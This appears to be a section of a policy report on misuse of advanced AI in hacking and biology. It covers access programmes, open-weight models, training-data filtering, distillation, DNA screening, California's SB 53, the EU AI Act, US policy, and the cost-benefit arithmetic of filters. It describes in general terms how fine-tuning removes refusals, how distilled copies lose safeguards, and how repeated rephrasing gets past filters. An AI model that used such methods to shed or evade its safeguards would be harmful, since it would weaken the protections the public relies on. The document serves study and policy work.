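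Small organisations benefit somewhat even without access to the model. A village clinic uses the same browser and operating system as a large bank, so it benefits when Mozilla or Microsoft repairs a flaw. But nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to examine the clinic's booking website or the software a small local supplier wrote for its equipment. The clinic can scan these with a public model, but it has nobody to sort real flaws from false alarms. It would therefore gain a great deal from Mythos Preview's accuracy, which Epoch considers the model's main advantage in searching for flaws.

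Anthropic's October rules give independent researchers less access than companies. A person who applies alone can get only the lowest tier, which is for defence, and needs a paid subscription. Many bug bounty hunters work alone, and part of their job is to show that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because it fears that they might pass the capabilities on or use them for another purpose.

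Giving more organisations access also raises the risk that the tool leaks. Suppose each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. A leak does less damage once other companies offer similar models, so it makes sense to start with a few organisations and admit more over time. Anthropic has broadly done this, although defenders were exposed while they waited for access.

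### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Epoch's estimate implies a similar date. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, an average leading model would reach its level in about November 2026, with a plausible range of July 2026 to May 2027.

OpenAI had probably caught up by November. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the best models for such work. Google also offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions.

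These rivals of Anthropic also restrict access, so defenders' lead over criminals lasts longer than Anthropic's lead over its competitors. The NCSC found in November that attackers were using cheap open-weight models and resold access. Defenders' lead will shrink as open-weight models improve, or if a company releases a very capable model without adequate safeguards.

Defenders have not found every flaw during their lead. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview in the spring, and researchers with GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious ones that were previously unknown. Of the 948 Linux vulnerabilities, 588 were also previously unknown, though an attacker would already need ordinary access to the computer to use the exploits. Defenders need early access to every new model if each one finds flaws that the last one missed.

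They also need more people to check, write and install repairs. Three security organisations warned in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them, according to CyberScoop. AI companies have little influence over when users install a patch. If defenders repair a flaw six months before criminals could have found it, but a hospital takes eight months to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for at least two months, and possibly all eight if criminals learn about the flaw from the patch.

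## Models that anyone can download

OpenAI cannot switch off gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Anyone can download the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI took the files down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people download the larger version more than three million times a month. By contrast, when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch that model off for everyone, because customers use it over the internet and never hold a copy.

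### What stops working

Classifiers, bans and vetting all depend on the developer running the model itself. Some developers publish a classifier with the weights, which helps a school or business that wants one, but nobody has to use it. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer has no account to close or application to refuse. It also has no record of what users ask, so it cannot investigate them as Anthropic investigated the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

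A model's trained refusals come with every downloaded copy, but users can remove them. Casper and colleagues write that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that someone with enough data and effort can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can only try to make this laborious.

Some open-weight models are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to TechInformed. That is far too many for a home computer, so most users will reach it through a hosting company, which can run classifiers and close accounts. But smaller models soon catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

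In April 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and a research centre of the Department of Homeland Security ran a closed-door session where House members tried out models that no longer refuse harmful requests (Nickel, 2026, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*). The centre's researchers had also given the same request for an attack plan to an ordinary model, which refused, and to an altered one, which produced a plan. The organisers used American and foreign models but concealed their names, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

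The demonstration is good evidence that refusals can disappear completely, but weak evidence of uplift. One congressman said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but the main obstacle is obtaining the nuclear material, which no chatbot can supply. Nickel does not mention anyone checking whether the answers were correct.

### What science gains from open release

Training a leading model costs far more than a university can afford, but a laboratory that downloads one pays only for the computers and electricity to run it. This affordable access matters most to the researchers whom vetting programmes leave out.

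A hospital can also analyse patient records, and a drug company can analyse its unpublished molecules, without sending them to anyone, but only if the organisation runs the model itself. Anthropic found that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using a Kimi model, and some of the requests contained sensitive information.

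Releasing a model openly makes experiments easier to repeat, because a scientist can keep the exact version that produced a result. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. A researcher halfway through a study of the updated model would have had to start again. The export controls on Fable 5 caused a similar interruption.

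Researchers can also examine and alter an open model's internal workings without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Much of the evidence about safeguards later in this section comes from research on open models. However, researchers cannot tell from the weights alone what data a developer trained the model on or how the developer tested it, and Casper and colleagues want developers to publish more about both.

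Defenders benefit as well. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested open models by counting how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which shows little about a model that users can alter. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore altered the model itself, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind as one who has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

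The researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3 to assess how capable it was in absolute terms, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to assess how much it added to what people could already download. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

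In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the others. It answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four other tests, which OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

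The alteration barely improved the model's hacking. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of models that people could already download, but did not substantially advance them. This helped OpenAI decide to publish the model. Epoch's general index of model capability gives their conclusion some independent support. On that index, gpt-oss scores 141, compared with 142 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 and 146 for an Alibaba model released eleven days before gpt-oss, although the margins of error overlap.

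The study had several weaknesses:

- It could only set a minimum for the worst case. The researchers had small sets of specialist training data and simple tools, and a later attacker may have better methods.
- Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and none took place in a laboratory.
- The researchers altered gpt-oss but not its rivals. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it does not undermine the finding of low marginal risk.

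An open model with the same ability as o3 is more dangerous than o3, because OpenAI ran o3 on its own computers, where it could monitor users and close accounts. Nobody can do either with an open model. The stronger argument for release is that o3 fell below OpenAI's threshold, so a model of similar ability should not have needed those protections. That argument depends on whether OpenAI chose the right threshold and judged o3 correctly.

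Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small steps could still reach a dangerous level.

### How far open models have come since

In April 2026, eight months after gpt-oss, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. It scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, above gpt-oss at 141 and o3 at 147. The index measures general ability, not danger, but the result shows that a reassuring comparison can quickly become outdated, because anyone could by then download a model more capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had used as its point of comparison.

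Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about four to eight months. Epoch measured an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. The estimates differ partly because the testers used different tasks and models.

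In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If that gap holds, open models will match the closed models of November 2026 by about May or June 2027. The NCSC found that open models are already useful to attackers. Epoch also showed that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit.

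CAISI called GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards mixed and found that they allowed the model to help develop exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in government tests, according to TechInformed. Since users can remove such safeguards, their weakness matters most when people use the models unmodified.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep an open model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. This leaves less for an attacker to recover than refusal training does, because refusal training teaches the model not to answer but leaves the knowledge in it.

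*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several small language models from scratch, identical except for their training data. They trained one on the full dataset and, for the others, removed documents that contained terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which cut the removals there to about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

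The researchers then gave the models exam questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version that is hardest to answer by guessing. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. The strict filter also removed many harmless documents, and standard tests might not reveal everything the models lost.

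Researchers could undo earlier safeguards, which were added after training, within a few hundred rounds of retraining. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 rounds, more than ten times as many, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the amount used in the models' original training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filtering would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text would be the harder part. The harmless material and exam questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and dangerous material might require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore protects best against people who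 lack both technical skill and specialist knowledge.

Filtering a model's training data does not help if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, because they lacked certain facts but could still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right document gains little from a model that reads it. This is less true of beginners, who often need help to understand what they have found.

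A second method, applied after training to disrupt how the models handle dangerous subjects, made them worse at using supplied passages. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, which brought no clear benefit.

The weakness could be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a library of sensitive biology only when vetted scientists use it. This form of trusted access would keep the knowledge outside the model.

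### Newer results on filtering

A filter's effect depends heavily on its details. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an older filter for dangerous material and also roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved those collections, and found no clear difference in biological ability. This is unsurprising if the same facts appear in many documents, because randomly removing 500 of 1,000 documents that explain a technique would still leave plenty to learn from.

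In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, with an equivalent fraction of about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,000 times as many.

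In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge while the model was learning everything else. Relearning it then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Undoing such a safeguard could still be affordable, however. If undoing a filter cost $80, undoing a safeguard 20 times as durable would cost $1,600.

The results are less encouraging for specialised biology software. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without virus proteins, which made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect virus proteins but left them about as good with other proteins. Most of the loss involved a single family of viruses, and some others were hardly affected. Retraining restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Much of the relevant data is in public databases, so leaving it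 out of training gives less protection here than it might for a language model.

Attackers and defenders need the same hacking knowledge, so filtering it out of a model's training data also removes some useful ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, while a similar version without this filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often but still outperformed its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the improvement of publicly available hacking tools without stopping it.

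### Copying a model without its safeguards

Restrictions on a closed model can also fail if another developer copies its abilities. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a second model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to developers who do it secretly with Claude, using false accounts and stolen access keys. Since February 2026, it has identified such campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

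Anthropic found that its safeguards "do not transfer" to copies trained on Claude's answers. Those answers do not include Anthropic's classifiers or account monitoring. A copy could learn Claude's habit of refusing only if the collected answers included enough refusals, and a developer who wants coding skill has no reason to collect them. The developer has to add its own protections, and if it publishes the weights, users can remove them.

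Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a copied model can pick up the original's dangerous abilities even when the answers used to train it hardly mention biology or hacking. The copy probably learns to reason better in general and can apply this to information it already contains. Blocking only dangerous questions therefore will not solve the problem. Anthropic published no figures from these experiments, and it competes with the laboratories it accuses, so outside researchers should repeat the experiments. They could do this safely with open models and a harmless subject, such as medicine.

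Strong safeguards on the original model still help somewhat. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, tried to copy hacking skills from Fable but gave up after Anthropic's filters spoiled the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. A careful company can thus protect its own model, but the copying may move to models with weaker safeguards.

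### Screening DNA orders

Once someone has downloaded a model, the remaining barriers to misuse are physical. A RAND report from August 2026 proposes nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, Axios reports, including controls on materials, better detection of misuse and limits on who can use the most sensitive biological data. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants to keep such data available to legitimate scientists through different levels of access, but limits on public data could still slow research.

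Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one such check on materials. Most laboratories don't make long pieces of DNA themselves. Instead, a scientist sends a company the sequence of chemical letters they need, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Companies that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks worrying, a specialist examines the order and may ask about the project, refuse the sale or contact the authorities.

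Gene synthesis companies began screening largely by choice. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. That is a share of capacity, not of companies, so many smaller suppliers may be outside the consortium.

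Governments have been slower to make screening compulsory. Under a 2024 US federal framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that declared that they screened their orders, and funding agencies would check the scientists' choice of supplier. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

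Rules tied to public funding do not cover privately funded buyers. The mandatory screening that GovAI recommends would address this. National rules do not bind suppliers that operate only abroad, so covering them requires agreement between countries. Mandatory screening would also help companies that already screen, since they pay for specialists and sometimes delay orders, while competitors can avoid both.

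Screening is a small burden for most scientists, because few of them order anything that resembles a dangerous organism. A vaccine laboratory may have to explain its work, but the supplier can ask questions about a specific order, which makes the request easier to judge than an anonymous question to a chatbot. Computer crime has no comparable checkpoint, because a criminal with an open model needs no delivery from a supplier.

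## What the law requires of developers

Companies adopted most of the safeguards described so far by choice. Inglesby complained that Anthropic's biology investigations were voluntary, and the same is true of many filters, vetting programmes and published test results. California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to do some of this work, while the US federal government has relied mainly on cooperation.

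### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) calculations. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. A company whose model took less computing to train has no duties under the law, however capable the model is.

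The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
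- escape the control of its developer or user.

Most known misuse falls outside this definition. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had each paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, far less than $1 billion. Many criminals also chose targets and reviewed results, which probably counts as supervising the agent.

California's definition leaves out information that the public can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It thus measures marginal risk against books and the internet, and a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Under Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, by contrast, a jailbreak scores zero if other AI models already give the same help. It is less clear how California's exception applies to coaching, where every fact may be public but the advice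 on a beginner's particular mistake is not.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

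SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not prescribe any particular test or set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

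The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. This protection matters because outsiders see only what the company publishes.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-weight models at this level are not exempt.

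*Article 55* of the AI Act requires these developers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists risks that need attention, including lower barriers to weapons development and help with finding and exploiting software flaws.

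The details of developers' duties under EU law are in a voluntary code of practice signed by companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that does not sign must show the Commission, the EU's executive body, that it meets its duties in another way.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to examine four risks for every model it covers. The model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people. It could also enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The other two risks are loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The cyber category includes attacks that people direct, which California's definition does not cover.

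For each of these risks, the company defines measurable levels of capability and explains which levels are acceptable and with what safeguards. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

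Signatories must also let enough independent evaluators test the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Fable 5's filter blocked some of its evaluators' questions, a problem this requirement could reduce. However, people could disagree about how many evaluators are "enough", and a company can comply while turning many away. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice.

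### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, under Article 92, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission request further safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

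*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The European Commission says its AI Office, which enforces these rules, prefers to begin with technical discussions and use formal powers if those fail. Enforcement also depends on staff who can judge the evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

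### One dangerous finding under both laws

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code learns, shortly before release, that its new model gives beginners significant help towards a biological weapon. The model exceeds both computing thresholds, and the company plans to sell it in California and the EU.

| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | Publish a risk framework | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of knowing the model will reach it |
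| Between the finding and release | Follow its own framework | Reduce the risk and release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| At release | Publish a summary of the assessment and results | Give the AI Office a detailed report, which may be up to 15 working days late if the office agrees and gets an interim version |
| If a mass-casualty attack follows | Report it within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report it within 10 days of learning that the model was involved in a death |
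| The company's own choice | Whether to release the model and with which safeguards, unless its framework commits it | How to define acceptable risk and which safeguards to use, although the Commission can challenge both |

Neither law treats the finding as an incident, because nobody has been hurt. The company therefore has no urgent duty to warn either government. If it abandons the model, the public may never learn the test results.

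California's definition also leaves some doubt about whether the finding counts, because it refers to "expert-level" help, and a model can help beginners a great deal without matching an expert. The company is the first to judge whether the finding counts. The finding fits the EU code more clearly, because the code explicitly mentions lowering barriers to entry.

The EU code and SB 53 differ more if the company makes the discovery after release. A signatory to the EU code must bring the risk back to an acceptable level, if necessary by withdrawing the model, and update its report to the AI Office within a reasonable time. SB 53 requires a new public summary only when the company releases another model or substantially changes the existing one. Until then, the company must follow its framework and avoid misleading statements about the risk, but it need not announce the finding.

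Both laws let the developer decide first whether its model is safe enough, and neither requires official approval before release. In the EU, though, the developer has to explain its decision to a regulator that can test the model and disagree.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

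The order concerns computer security and does not mention biology. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Companies and officials can then choose together which partners get early access. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public gets the model. PBS instead describes the period as coming before public release.

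Participation in the framework is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence or approval process. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that the order still sets up much of the system for reviewing models before release. The framework also leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

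Other parts of the order help defenders. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches. The order also aims to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to security tools, which could help some of the organisations that Project Glasswing left out. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

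The developer in the example would have nothing to do under this order unless its model was also good at hacking. Even then, it could decline the government's offer to test the model.

### Congress and the courts

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

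By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Members of both chambers had by then introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but these two proposals were still drafts.

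Either draft could displace SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. The House version would replace SB 53 with another disclosure law, while the Senate version would give the federal government a power that California lacks.

In the best-known court challenge to a state AI law, the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's rules on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A ruling against Colorado would not by itself invalidate SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks instead, but the intervention shows that the federal government is willing to oppose state AI laws in court.

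### Whether testing should be compulsory

People who want binding tests before release argue that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model loses money while it waits to release it, and rivals may overtake it, so it has a reason to interpret unclear results as reassuring. Supporters also argue that a fine after a biological attack would come too late, and they point out that governments already require drug companies to test medicines before selling them.

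Drug regulators, however, have a much clearer idea of what a trial has to show. The Active Site trial took eight weeks, and too few participants succeeded to settle whether AI had helped. A law that made release depend on such a trial could delay every model without reliably identifying the dangerous ones. This is a stronger objection to a fixed pass mark than to compulsory testing. A law can instead require developers to test their models and show officials the results, and allow officials to block a release only on strong evidence.

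Supporters of voluntary cooperation can argue that government testers have information companies lack, including classified information about weapons programmes. Companies may also share more when the results cannot lead to a fine, and testers can change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited leading specialists without having any regulation to enforce, and the experts behind the EU code cited its recruitment as an example for Brussels.

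This approach is weak because the least careful developer can refuse to take part, and a cooperative one can leave when the results become inconvenient. When cooperation broke down over Fable 5, officials turned to export controls. A law with clear grounds for stopping a release might have been more predictable for both the company and the government.

Others would punish misuse rather than regulate the tools. Millions of people use the same assistant harmlessly, and fraud, extortion and computer intrusion are crimes with or without AI. Prosecutors can examine what a person did instead of predicting what a model might enable. This argument is persuasive for ordinary cybercrime, where offenders need to collect money, often strike repeatedly and leave evidence that investigators can follow.

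The case for relying on criminal punishment is much weaker for mass killing than for fraud. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and prosecutors cannot easily reach an attacker whom a foreign government protects. Punishing the attacker also gives the developer no reason to fix a dangerous model unless the developer is liable too. A duty to test and disclose before release is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for fraud, even though the tests are still imprecise.

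## Weighing scientific benefit against misuse

Neither California nor the EU tells developers how strict a biology or security filter should be, so each company has to decide how much useful work it will block for the sake of safety. The basic rule is to tighten a safeguard when the expected harm this prevents exceeds the value of the legitimate work it impedes. For a filter, that means comparing two products:

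harm prevented = extra harmful questions stopped × chance that an answer would have led to an attack × damage done by the attack

work impeded = extra harmless questions blocked × value lost per question

A company can estimate fairly well how many harmless questions its filter blocks by having staff read a random sample of the blocked questions. It can also test the filter with harmful questions to see what share are caught, although real attackers may word theirs differently. It cannot count the harmful questions that get through, because the filter has classified them as harmless.

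The value lost when an assistant refuses a question varies widely. A student who has to look up a definition elsewhere loses a minute, while a drug company might lose weeks. An attack could kill anywhere from a few people to millions. The chance that an answer leads to an attack is the least certain of these quantities, because it includes only attacks that would not have happened without the answer.

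### An example with invented numbers

Users send an assistant 10 million biology questions, and 100 of them are harmful. The company can choose between two filters:

| | Strict filter | Looser filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions caught | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Harmless questions blocked | 100,000 | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| Cost at $20 per harmless question blocked | $2 million | $300,000 | $1.7 million |

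Harmful questions are so rare that more than 99% of the questions either filter blocks are harmless, even though both filters are accurate by ordinary standards. The strict one wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless questions, and the looser one 0.15%.

The strict filter prevents five more harmful answers for an extra $1.7 million. If each of those answers had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, stopping them would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and the strict filter would be worth the extra cost. If the chance were one in ten million, the filter would prevent only $0.5 million of expected harm and would not be worth it. The break-even chance is about one in 3 million.

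The strict filter's average cost can be misleading because the looser filter would have caught 90 of the 95 harmful questions the strict one catches. The last five cost $340,000 each, which is more than the expected damage of $100,000 if a harmful answer has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Averaged over all 95, the cost is about $21,000 per question, well below that damage.

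The looser filter is much easier to justify. It costs about $3,300 for each harmful question it catches, so it is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is greater than about 1 in 300 million. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ thirtyfold could therefore both want a filter and disagree only about how strict it should be.

The example also assumes that attackers ask only once. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten versions of a question has about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the strict filter and about a 65% chance with the looser one. Account monitoring helps because repeated attempts are easier to notice than a single question.

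### How fallback and vetting change the result

Sending blocked questions to a weaker model still gives most users a useful answer. If this cuts the loss per question from $20 to $2, the strict filter's extra cost falls to $170,000, and the filter is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 29 million. If the weaker model still gives attackers half as much help as the stronger one, the filter prevents only half the harm, and the chance must be above about 1 in 15 million.

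Vetting removes some false positives. If professional biologists send 60% of the extra blocked questions, and the company spends $200,000 on checking who they are and letting them through, the total cost falls from $1.7 million to $880,000 and the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 5.7 million. If one of the five harmful questions comes from someone the company has approved, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 4.5 million.

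A company can also be stricter about some subjects than others. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose sorting biology questions into three categories. Models would refuse a small set of the most dangerous questions from the public, answer dual-use research questions only for verified scientists, and always answer ordinary biology questions. Marshall and colleagues argue that current safeguards force a choice between safety and usefulness partly because they are poorly targeted.

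In the example, four of the five extra harmful questions might concern one narrow subject that accounts for 5,000 of the 85,000 extra false positives. Being strict about that subject alone would cost $100,000, or $25,000 for each harmful question caught. That would be worthwhile even if the chance were as low as 1 in 40 million.

### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

The damage in the example is roughly what economists would assign to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, if they value a life at $8.75 million as some US government analyses do. In 2025, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic of at least that size in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

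| Scenario | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the last scenario, developers would have to keep leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Because the scenario combines these safeguards, the survey cannot show how much a single chatbot filter would contribute.

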